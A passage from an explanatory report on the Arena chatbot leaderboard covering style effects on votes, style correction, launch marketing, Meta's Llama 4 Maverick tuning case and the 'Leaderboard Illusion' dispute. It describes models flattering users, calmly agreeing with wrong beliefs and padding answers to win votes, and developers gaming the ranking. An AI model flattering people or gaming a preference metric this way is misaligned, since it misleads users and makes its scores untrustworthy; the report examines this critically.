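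Length looks less important here than in Arena's own analysis, where it had by far the largest effect. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the French study used the plain difference in tokens, while LMSYS divided that difference by the two answers' total. LMSYS's measure gives more weight to differences between short answers, which is where length seems to matter most. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% when the answers were shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% when they were longer.

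Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full fit, it was associated with 15.8% better odds of winning when voters had seen one answer from each model, but only 3.1% after two or more turns. Bold text may help more when voters have little else to judge by. But voters chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or habits. Vocabulary had nearly the same association with winning in both groups.

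A small advantage per battle can move a model many places in a crowded ranking. When the fit included all the features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live page in July 2026, the site's own style correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

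### Is style a bias or part of a good answer?

The corrected ranking may not be the true one, because there is a reasonable case that style control removes some real quality. Headings make a long explanation easier to use, and LMSYS pointed out that working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The corrected ranking looks more plausible because it places GPT-5.3 first instead of 47th, but that judgment relies on what people already believed about the model.

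The fit estimates a separate strength for each model, so the weight on length reflects how much more often a model wins when it writes more than usual. If the model writes more because there is more to say, the weight includes the value of a complete answer. The correction then subtracts points from every model in proportion to its usual length. A model whose answers run one standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses about 43 points, whether the extra text is useful or padding.

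Zilinskas and colleagues compared the voting ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability that does not depend on votes, for the 38 models that appeared in both. Correcting the ranking for style lowered its agreement with the index, though it should have raised it if style were pure distraction. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.717 for the uncorrected ranking, 0.703 for the formatting-corrected one and 0.635 for the fully corrected one.

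The formatting correction slightly lowered the correlation on all seven capability measures with enough overlap, and the full correction lowered it on six. Every difference could be due to chance, and the measures overlap, so these aren't seven independent results. The comparison also lacked GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved most on the live page. Still, a correction that mainly removed distraction should have raised the correlation on some measures, and the only increase was on a coding test with ten models. The results fit better with the idea that presentation carries some information about quality, but they are far too imprecise to establish it.

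Caoui uses an economic approach to ask how much of the recent improvement in chatbots, as users experience it, comes from intelligence. The study treats each vote as a choice between the two answers and a minimum standard that both may fail. It assumes that an answer's value to the user depends on its length, formatting, readability and tone, and on the model's benchmark scores, reasoning ability and context window (how much text it can take in at once). It also allows tastes to vary by person and prompt.

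Caoui used these estimated tastes to calculate how much more users gained from the chatbots available in July 2025 than from those available in July 2024, using a mix of prompts that matches ordinary ChatGPT use. The value per user rose by 38% if people pick the best chatbot for each question, and by 54% if they stick to one company. Model intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain and 71% of the gain for coding. For practical guidance, such as advice and how-to questions, presentation accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain.

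So capability mattered most, but presentation still mattered a good deal. The 61% is intelligence's share of the gain between two years, not the share of votes that intelligence decides. It could also be too low or too high. Caoui counts length as presentation but acknowledges that longer answers are often more complete, so some of the remaining 39% may be substance. Caoui also infers the value of intelligence by comparing models with high and low benchmark scores. If developers who improved those scores also got better at pleasing people in ways the study didn't measure, the 61% would be too high.

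Some of the preferences in the study are hard to defend as a concern for quality. Voters preferred neutral answers to tentative ones, which use phrases such as "this might help". Caoui estimates that a tentative answer would win only about 45% of decisive battles against an otherwise identical neutral one. Caution is sometimes just evasive, but the penalty is the same when a model is right to be unsure.

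Tastes also differ between people, much more for presentation than for intelligence. Caoui assumes that each taste follows a bell curve. The average for bold text is 0.103 and the standard deviation is 0.680, which implies that about 44% of users would rather have less of it. The figure is about 47% for emoji and about a quarter for length. Almost nobody prefers a less capable model. Whether a style feature counts as bias or quality may therefore have no single answer, since extra bold type can help one reader and annoy another, while an Arena score, corrected or not, reflects only an average.

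A site could separate the effect of presentation from that of content by showing voters the same answer with its formatting added or removed at random and seeing whether the votes change. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. In September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for arenas to run such trials.

### Flattery and other unmeasured features

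Even a perfect estimate of these weights would correct only for features that someone has counted. Anything else that wins votes stays in the model's score because the fit has no separate term for it. For example, varied vocabulary had the largest clearly positive association in the full French analysis, but none of the style terms that Arena has described covers it.

Flattery is a more worrying one. Suppose that a model praises the user in half of its answers, that its rivals never do, and that praise raises the odds of winning by 20%. If the answers are otherwise alike in length and formatting, the model's estimated strength will rise by about 16 points, roughly the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. If the praise also makes answers longer, the length term will absorb some of the effect, but it will also lower the scores of other models that write long answers without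 flattery.

The tone correction would catch flattery that sounds enthusiastic. It would miss a model that calmly agrees with a user who is wrong, because the tone classifier is instructed to ignore the user's messages and so can't detect whether an answer corrects a false belief or confirms it. Nobody in these studies measured flattery directly, so its effect on Arena's ranking could be small. But a developer who trained a model to agree with people in a neutral tone, at ordinary length and without much bold type, would keep nearly all the votes gained by agreeing.

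## Arena rank as a launch target and marketing claim (2024 to 2026)

Developers have a reason to court Arena's voters only if a high rank is worth having, and by the spring of 2024 a change at the top was already news. On 27 March the technology site Ars Technica reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 had overtaken GPT-4, quoting the software developer Simon Willison. Two weeks later Willison wrote on his blog that it was big news that Cohere's Command R+ had reached sixth place, the highest of any non-proprietary model. In July the Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, wrote that rankings like Arena's were a better way to judge new chatbots than the usual benchmarks.

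### Code names and launch day

On 29 April 2024 a model that no company had announced appeared on Arena under the name "gpt2-chatbot". Visitors could select it in direct chat, and many tried it and compared their findings. Willison asked it about people and conference speakers, found its answers as good as GPT-4 Turbo's and sometimes better, and guessed it was an OpenAI preview. About a week later an error message exposed details of OpenAI's systems and confirmed his guess. By then the model had a new name, "im-also-a-good-gpt-chatbot", and appeared only in battles.

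People spent more than a week discussing a product OpenAI hadn't announced. OpenAI may not have planned this, since LMSYS already had a written policy on testing unreleased models under code names, and a developer could run such a test just to get the results. But the episode clearly showed that a mystery model attracts attention.

Later launches were more orderly. The developer gives Arena an unreleased model, which appears in battles under a code name and collects votes until launch day, when its real name and score are published together. An early version of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was tested as "chocolate". On 18 February 2025 Arena's account congratulated xAI in a post, reproduced by Latin Times, announcing that "chocolate" now ranked first and was the first model to score above 1,400. VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro likewise launched in November 2025 with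 a preliminary score from pre-release voting.

The developer can therefore advertise a verdict from the public before most of the public has used the model. The voters may also be unusual, because people who know that a mystery model is on the site and come looking for it are probably more likely than other voters to be hobbyists. In May 2026, Arena revised the score of an OpenAI image model and explained that the new figure reflected its "full user base", which is one hint that early scores can come from only some of Arena's users.

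### The exchanges of first place

In November 2024, Google and OpenAI traded the lead within eight days. Google's experimental model Gemini-Exp-1114 reached first place on the 14th. It scored 1344 from just over 6,000 votes, against 1301 for Google's previous best, according to Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*. Despite that headline, the two companies shared first place. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* reported that Gemini won exactly half of its battles against GPT-4o and lost the lead when the scores were adjusted for style.

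OpenAI took first place on 20 November with a new version of ChatGPT-4o. A day later Google released Gemini-Exp-1121, which scored 20 points more than its week-old predecessor. Arena's announcement, quoted by TestingCatalog (2024), began "Woah, huge news again". It listed the new Gemini as tied with OpenAI's model overall and second with style control. Willison and, later, Singh and colleagues described this tie as Google regaining the top spot. Google then led alone from 6 December with another version, according to Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024).

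A 20-point gain means the new Gemini would win about 53% of decisive battles against the old one. Few users would notice that difference, but it prompted a new round of announcements. The top-ranked model also wasn't necessarily more useful. Willison noted that both of Google's November models accepted only 32,000 tokens of input, far fewer than other Gemini models, so they were a poor choice for very long documents.

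OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both reached the top of the leaderboard on 4 March 2025, two weeks after an early version of Grok 3 first did. Singh and colleagues think it is hard to explain how developers responded to rivals so quickly unless they were testing several versions at once. Google seems likely to have done this, since it led twice in a week with different models. The two March results are weaker evidence, because a company could also hold back a single finished model until a rival releases one.

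### How companies word the claim

By 2025, launch posts from Google and xAI regularly cited Arena rank. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, from March, described the ranking as a measure of human preferences and presented the model's first place as a sign of a capable model with "high-quality style". In June, Google reported how many points an updated version had gained. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) came out a day apart in November.

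| Launch | Rank and score | Advertised lead or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | First | "a significant margin" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro update, June | First on text (1470) and web development (1443) | 24 and 35 points over the previous version |
| GPT-5, August | No mention of Arena | None |
| Grok 4.1, 17 November | First (1483) and second (1465) on text | 31 points over the best model from another company |
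| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | First on text (1501) and web development (1487) | None in points |

Companies came to describe the rank differently. In March Google connected it partly with style, which is reasonable given what wins votes. In November Hassabis and colleagues listed the score under a heading about reasoning, beside science and mathematics tests, and xAI listed its own under "State-of-the-Art General Capability". VentureBeat called the table a "text-reasoning leaderboard", though reasoning is only one of the things that can decide a vote.

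xAI's post is also unusually open about what the company was trying to improve. It had used large-scale reinforcement learning to optimise Grok's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models as judges. For two weeks before the launch it ran blind comparisons on its own users, who preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous Grok 64.78% of the time. If that figure leaves out ties, it corresponds to a lead of about 106 Arena points. The old model, Grok 4, had ranked 33rd.

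OpenAI did not follow the common practice of quoting an Arena rank when it launched GPT-5, its largest launch of the year. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) cited tests in mathematics, coding, image understanding and health. It also reported a preference result of OpenAI's own, in which outside experts chose GPT-5 pro over the ordinary reasoning version 67.8% of the time on more than 1,000 prompts.

### Was xAI's lead larger than the error?

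xAI advertised its 31 points as a "commanding margin" and gave neither error margins nor vote counts, so a check has to borrow them from similar cases. In the text ranking of July 2026, IT之家 listed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a margin of ±11 points after 3,024 votes. Suppose that the scores of Grok 4.1 and its closest outside rival were both that uncertain. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap between them is

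√(11² + 11²) ≈ 16 points

The true gap would then plausibly lie between 15 and 47 points, so the lead would be real. Zero would be plausible only if both margins were about ±22 or wider. Kimi K3 had a margin that wide in July's coding ranking, with only 798 votes. Unless xAI's score was based on similarly few votes, its lead was larger than the sampling error.

The word "commanding" is harder to defend, because a 31-point lead means Grok 4.1 would win about 544 of 1,000 decisive battles against its closest rival from another company.

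Google's lead over xAI the next day was much less secure. Gemini 3 Pro's 1501 was 18 points above Grok 4.1, and with the same assumed margins the true gap could be as small as 2. Singh and colleagues found a gap almost as large between two identical copies of a Cohere model that they entered in March 2025. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with margins of roughly 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them.

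These calculations don't account for any advantage from picking the best of several private variants, or for later changes in the score. By July 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had 41,290 votes and a score of 1486 ±4, 15 points below the figure in its launch post. Early luck may explain part of the fall, as may changes in the voters, the opponents or Arena's statistical method, which the site had adjusted in May.

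### What first place buys

The clearest benefit of a top Arena rank is press coverage. Fortune's (2025) list of what was new in Gemini 3 began with its Arena score, ahead of a science benchmark. xAI gained much less from reaching first place because, as VentureBeat reported in its article on the Grok launch, Gemini 3 displaced Grok 4.1 within hours. By contrast, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could write in the Gemini 3 post that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped the leaderboard for more than six months.

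A high Arena rank can also draw attention to an update that the company barely explains. In March 2025 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o in a single Twitter post with four short bullet points, one of which promised fewer emoji. Willison found this frustrating, but concluded from the model's second place on Arena that the update was worth knowing about. Blind votes by thousands of people give outsiders evidence beyond the company's own claim that a model has improved, although the votes measure preference.

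The same blog gives an example of how poorly such a result may predict performance on other tasks. In January 2025 Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, shared first place on Copilot Arena, an offshoot where programmers vote on code suggestions in their editor. On Aider Polyglot, a separate coding test, it scored 11%, against 48% for DeepSeek V3. Both results may be fair, because Copilot Arena tests suggestions for the next few lines and Aider Polyglot tests whole exercises, but a buyer who saw only the first result would have formed a very different view of the model.

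It is much harder to tell whether first place brings in customers or investors. Google put Gemini 3 into its search engine on launch day, and its Gemini app already had more than 650 million monthly users, so any growth could have come from distribution alone. A high rank probably matters more to a company without that reach, though the coverage of Command R+ is evidence only that a high rank brings attention.

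According to Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, developers often finish with several candidate models that excel at different tasks, and a clear lead on an Arena-style ranking can tip the decision about which one to release.

### The claim in autumn 2026

The lead in the text ranking still changes quickly and still makes headlines. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1509 points in late September, Gemini 4 Argon overtook it with 1525 four days later, and Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 1528 at the end of October. By 22 November Google held the top three places, although in 杨's figures its third-placed model, Gemini 4 Neon, was tied with Meta's Muse Wonder at 1512 points.

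Some of the coverage has become more careful. In a mid-November headline, IT之家 said Carbon had stormed to the top, but in the article it treated the four-point gap between Carbon and Argon as a tie. In its weekly digests, it also reminds readers that the votes reflect subjective preference and that scores from different Arena rankings shouldn't be compared.

The biggest change in these claims is that arena rank now appears alongside other measures. 杨 followed the text ranking with the cost of a task and results for coding and for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out jobs in many steps. In the agent ranking that 杨 cited, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, Neon second and Carbon fourth. Argon, second on text, was only eleventh, so the text ranking would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for agent work.

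Arena opened its own agent ranking in June 2026. It uses votes and signals from people's working sessions, such as whether they download the files, object to what the agent did or make it try again. Arena's changelog records when each new model entered each ranking. The settings sometimes differ between rankings, and the last date for the text ranking comes from IT之家's weekly table.

| Model | Coding | Agents | Text |
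|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 September | 5 September | 2 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 September | 8 September | 11 September |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September | 14 September | 25 September |
| Grok 4.7 | 22 September | 24 September | 25 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 September | 27 September | 25 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 September | 30 September |
| Mistral Large 4 | 7 October | 8 October | 8 October |
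| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 24 October | By 15 November |

None of these models entered the text ranking before the coding one, and GPT-6 Astra was on the coding table for six days before it got a text score. The order may reflect how Arena schedules its updates more than what developers care about. Either way, the text score is now often the last to arrive, so it is less useful for a launch-day announcement. Agent and coding results seem to have taken over part of its role, though the news still covers it.

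The shift suits Chinese developers, whose models do better on other tables. In July IT之家 led with Kimi K3's first place in front-end development (building web pages) and its entry into the top ten on text. Its position in the text top ten was fragile, because the models in eighth, ninth and tenth place all had 1486 points. In September the outlet highlighted Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max's fourth place in front-end development, and in November Qwen4-Max's eighteenth place among agents. An editor chose these results, and the developers may advertise different ones. But because there are separate tables for text, coding, agents, search, images and video, a company that can't lead one of them can try to lead another.

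The highest-ranked Chinese model on the text table of 22 November was Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, 39 behind the leader, Carbon. With that gap, it would still win about 44% of decisive battles against Carbon.

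## Llama 4 and the tuning of models to voters (April 2025 and after)

The clearest public case of a developer fitting a model to voters' tastes is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta advertised the Arena score of a version that it had tuned for conversation and didn't release. That version ranked second, but its rank didn't help customers, who could download only a version that ranked 32nd.

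### Two models called Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, on 5 April. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter analysis of the launch, quotes Meta praising Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and citing "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on Arena. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. The experimental version probably cost about the same per token as Maverick, but it wrote longer answers, so each answer would have cost more.

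People who tried Maverick on other services got very different answers from the ones on Arena, even when they used the standing instructions that Meta recommended. The version on Arena was a different model, as indicated by the launch post's wording and the model's full name on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

In a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, Arena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected developers to, and should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and promised to change its policies. It also added the downloadable Maverick to the site. That model ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). By 17 April the experimental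 version was no longer among the top five models, although a score of 1417 would still have ranked second.

Sampling error doesn't explain the fall of thirty places. Arena accounted for error margins when it ranked models, so 31 models were clearly ahead of the released Maverick, and only one was clearly ahead of the experimental version. Still, thirty places can sound like a bigger difference than it is, because neighbouring models often had very close scores.

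### What the voters saw

The Decoder found that in the published battles, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. The released model lacked this expressive style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Interconnects called the experimental version's character "juvenile" and found the released model smart and reasonable in tone.

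In one published battle, about the video game Fortnite, a wordy, inaccurate answer full of emoji beat a short, correct one from Claude, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Llama 4 launch sparks open source debate* (2025). In another example of the style, from Surge AI, someone asked the model what time it was, and it replied with bold text, emoji and a list of options but didn't answer the question. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* mentions an answer that used family reunions to explain a technical part of language models.

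A reader who commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog wrote that nearly every answer from the model opened by praising the question, that many ran past 1,000 words on simple matters, and that the actual answer might come after 500. The reader guessed that the length helped hide mistakes, since a user will notice a wrong sum in the first line but may miss it in a long response. That is speculation, though it fits the founders' finding that voters sometimes overlooked factual errors.

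It is much less certain how often the winning answers were wrong. A Beebom reporter who read the battles was baffled that voters kept preferring answers that were often incorrect and too long (*Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*). But this was one person's reading after the controversy had started, not a blind check of a random sample. The differences in length, formatting and emoji are easier to establish because anyone can count them in the published text.

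### Meta's account

Meta first explained itself to the technology site The Verge. As paraphrased in heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company said that it experimented with all sorts of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious what developers would do with the open model. Despite its headline, the article noted that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But Meta had not mentioned that the score didn't apply to the freely available model.

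Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, responded on X to other complaints about the launch. Some people had accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests, and he replied that this was untrue and that "we would never do that". He attributed the model's uneven quality across services to early problems that he expected the services to fix within days. Those problems could explain some poor answers elsewhere, but not the difference between the two Arena ranks, which belonged to separate models.

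Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the fullest account of this tuning on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in remarks that Willison quoted on 1 May. He said that Meta had spent the past year fitting its models more closely to what people wanted from its own AI product. In his view, open benchmarks and rankings like Arena were often skewed toward uses that normal people don't have for such a product, and many were "easily gameable". He gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model although it was not near the top of Arena. He said it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune" a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", but that the released version, "the pure model", had no such tuning and so ranked lower. Meta would be guided mainly by its products rather than by these rankings.

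Zuckerberg's statement is unusually direct evidence, because the head of the company confirmed both that the tuning happened and that it raised the rank. It is weaker as a defence, because he objected to easily gamed rankings less than four weeks after Meta had used one to promote the launch. "Pure" is also a generous description of the released Maverick, which had been through preference training too. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a report on the launch, says that the last stage of Llama 4's training was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zuckerberg's claim can therefore only be that none of the released model's preference training was aimed at Arena.

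Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. In the passage quoted by Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. He also said that Zuckerberg had been very upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was leaving to start a company and had other complaints about Meta, so his account isn't neutral, but it agrees with Zuckerberg's on the central fact. It goes further in suggesting that Meta did this for more than one benchmark.

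### How much of the gain was style?

A developer can raise its model's leaderboard rank in two ways. It can make the model better at what voters ask for, such as fixing code, which also helps anyone else who needs the same thing. Or it can change how the answers look and sound while leaving them about as useful as before. Longer answers are hard to classify because some of the extra text may be worth reading.

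Most of the evidence suggests that style explains the gap between Maverick's experimental and released versions. The experimental version was presumably the same underlying model with different final training, so it is unlikely to have had much more knowledge than the released one. The released version also wasn't weak in general. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, initially gave it 49 points on a combined index of standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four points behind a recent version of DeepSeek V3. It did badly with very long texts, but few Arena prompts are nearly that long. It could therefore have ranked 32nd largely because voters found it dull.

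Length and formatting may not fully explain the experimental Maverick's high rank. If they did, one might expect style control, which adjusts for both, to push it much further down, but it fell only from second to fifth. In the table of 17 April, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell almost as far, both from joint second to fourth. However, the correction should also raise a plainer model, so the gap between the two Mavericks may have narrowed further because the released version rose. The released version's corrected rank would help to settle this, but The Decoder gives only its uncorrected one.

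The rest of the gain could have come from parts of the persona that the correction doesn't adjust for, such as praise and jokes. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version dropped when they also adjusted for tone and emoji. When they left length and formatting out of the fit, the weight on a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, so cheerful answers on Arena also tend to be long and heavily formatted, and it is hard to tell which of Maverick's traits won the votes. Emoji probably weren't essential, since OpenAI had promised fewer of them in its March update to GPT-4o, and that model was tied for second place in April with or without style control.

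Nobody outside Meta could settle the matter by testing, because Meta didn't release the experimental version's weights. With them, researchers could have run that version on the same mathematics and coding tests as the released model, or rewritten its answers in a plain style and asked people to vote again. Interconnects says that other open models have climbed Arena while getting worse at mathematics and code, but it doesn't name them, and there are no figures showing such a loss for Maverick.

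It is also uncertain whether Meta tuned the model to Arena itself. In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* (2025), Mowshowitz concluded that Meta had optimised for Arena or for a similar ranking that it used in training. He distinguished this from cheating, for which there was no proof. Panels of paid raters might reward the same habits as Arena's voters. But Meta was certainly testing models on Arena, where Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants in the run-up to the launch.

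The case shows that a laboratory could raise a model's rank substantially by tuning it to voters, and style very likely accounts for much of the rise. It doesn't show that the style reached ordinary users. People who downloaded Maverick got the plainer model. It is less clear which version Meta used in its own apps, though Zuckerberg's account suggests that the company was following the preferences of its app users rather than those of the voters.

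Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, points out that people judging one response at a time give too much weight to style, and asks why such models aren't more common if voters like them. One possible reason is that jokes that win a vote on one answer become tiresome over many. According to Interconnects, the chatty version damaged the launch because it was the easiest one to find and talk to. If so, the style that Arena's voters liked put off some of the people Meta most needed to impress.

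### What Arena changed

Arena's statement blamed Meta, but Arena had published the rank. Its March 2024 policy, written when the site belonged to LMSYS, was to share test results for unreleased models privately with the developer and then remove the models from the site. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena said it had always published results only for publicly available models. By that standard, the experimental Maverick didn't belong on the public leaderboard unless people could also use it elsewhere.

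The promised correction took some time to appear in the rules. The summer 2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the leaderboard to publicly available models and let developers test several variants before a release. It didn't require the tested and released models to be the same.

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The developer must also make the model available within two weeks of the score's publication and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. Arena marks the score as preliminary until the release or, if the model was tested under a code name, until enough new votes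 come in after the release.

Meta's launch claim would have violated these rules. Developers may still tune a model to voters, though, including by testing several variants and releasing the one that does best. The rules may even make it more likely that a tuned style reaches the public. In 2025 Meta could collect votes with one personality and release another. Under the current policy, a developer that wants the same rank has to release the personality that won the votes, or win votes with the one it already planned to release.

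### Evidence about other developers

No other developer has been as frank as Zuckerberg. The next best evidence comes from xAI, which openly described optimising Grok 4.1's style and personality, though with judgments from AI models and its own users, not from Arena. This is good evidence that a leading developer tunes style to people's preferences, but only indirect evidence that it tunes to Arena's voters.

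Arena has been open about the use of its tests in development. In 2025 LMArena said that code-named models help companies "experiment and learn about what to release publicly", and that developers differ in how they use and value human preferences. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds that developers receive conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. Votes therefore feed into decisions about what to build and release, as Arena intends. In these statements, Arena doesn't say which developers changed a model because of the votes, or whether they changed its manner or its abilities.

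A more specific report, though one that is harder to rely on, came from Business Insider in July 2025. It reported that contractors had worked on improving Grok 3's place on Arena's web-development ranking. According to a second-hand summary by AI CERTs, they worked through Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, and allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the ranking's tasks. Critics called this "hillclimbing", which means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on one test. Arena's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. The summary doesn't cover whether the work changed Grok's rank.

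Even if the report is entirely right, this would be a different kind of tuning from Maverick's. On WebDev Arena, as the ranking was first called, a voter describes a web page or small app, two models write the code, and the voter tries out both results. Practice on such tasks could make a model better at building web pages for anyone. xAI was also well behind in December 2024, with no model in the top six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the table by 196 points, enough to win about 76% of decisive battles against the model in second place.

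However, some of what a model could learn there was specific to the site. Willison asked for a page without React, a popular programming library, but both models used it anyway because their hidden instructions required it. The instructions also specified the programming language and the styling tool. A model trained with those tools would rise in this ranking without necessarily getting better at building web pages with other tools.

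The broadest suspicion, that people might not be getting the models they saw ranked, has the least evidence. FastML raised it, observing that about half of the models on the table in April 2025 had names with "experimental", "preview" or similar. Four of the top five on 17 April had such names. But model developers also use these labels for early versions that anyone can try. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, one of the four, was already on sale to developers that day.

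## Private testing and the dispute over "The Leaderboard Illusion" (April 2025 to 2026)

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which made public Meta's testing of 27 private variants, unreleased versions tested under code names. The audit covered two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Singh and colleagues accused Arena of letting a few large companies test many variants, publish one score and withhold the rest. They also thought Arena favoured those companies when choosing which models to show voters and which to retire.

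Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of a complaint. In late 2024 they noticed that voters rarely saw Cohere's Aya Expanse and asked the organisers why. During that exchange they learned that some developers were testing several model variants at once.

### Asking the models who made them

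Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to identify the variants while they were on the site. From January to March 2025 their program visited the site and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It asked both models who they were and who had trained them, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should have had little effect on the ranking.

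"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants on the main text ranking to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon, 2 to OpenAI and 1 to xAI. Meta had 16 more on the separate ranking for models that can read images. Cohere had 4 on the text ranking, which the researchers had entered as part of the study. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Responses from another 14 variants did not identify the models' makers.

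A model's statements about its origins are imperfect evidence. Four of the variants credited to Meta were identified from only one or two of their responses, and another company's model built on Meta's Llama might also call itself Llama. Arena's experimental routers, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, gave their name as ChatGPT. The three months also ended just before the launch of Llama 4, so other developers may have tested more at other times. Still, Arena's long reply didn't dispute the count of 27, and private testing was clearly common. According to LMArena, the site had run more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025, compared with a little over 400 public models.

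### What the best of many tries gains

Suppose that a company tests N variants and releases the one with the highest score. The score of variant k has three parts:

score = μ + δ_k + ε_k

Here μ is the average strength of the company's variants, and δ_k is how much more or less than average voters really like this one. ε_k is luck, the error that remains because the variant has received only a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that, against evenly matched opponents, luck has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points after n battles, which is 11 points after 1,000 battles and 6.3 after 3,000.

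The variant with the highest score tends to have been lucky, even though luck averages out to zero across all the variants. If F(x) is the chance that one variant scores below x, and the scores are independent, the chance that all N score below x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best of 2 is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 above, the best of 27 is 2.00 above, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above.

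The standard deviation in question combines both sources of variation:

σ_total = √(σ_true² + σ_luck²)

The expected gain is σ_total times the number for N. A fraction σ_true²/σ_total² of that gain reflects what voters prefer, and the rest is luck. The table assumes 3,000 battles per variant. The columns for differing variants also assume that their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is an illustrative figure from the paper, not a measurement.

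| Variants tested | Gain if identical | Gain if they differ | Real preference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

With 27 differing variants, the company would expect to publish a score 42 points above that of its average variant. If Arena retested the winner from scratch, the score would fall by about four points, and the remaining 38-point lead over the average variant would persist however many people voted.

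Nobody outside Meta and Arena can do this calculation with the real numbers, because the other variants' scores are secret. Twenty-seven may also be the wrong N, because Llama 4 came in more than one size and some of the variants may have been successive drafts rather than rival candidates for the same release.

The best-known figure from the dispute, a gain of 100 points, is unreliable. A summary box in "The Leaderboard Illusion" gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from testing twenty. Both can't be right under the same assumptions, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The larger figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the smaller one about 27. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. The abstract of the version Singh and colleagues published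 at NeurIPS 2025 gives no figure for the gain.

Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew scores from bell curves without running the Bradley-Terry model, and that an arbitrary choice of spread determined the result. The paper now describes simulated battles and Bradley-Terry fits, so the researchers seem to have accepted part of the criticism, but the spread is still an assumption. The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. For identical variants, Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 in the table above.

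### Luck and taste

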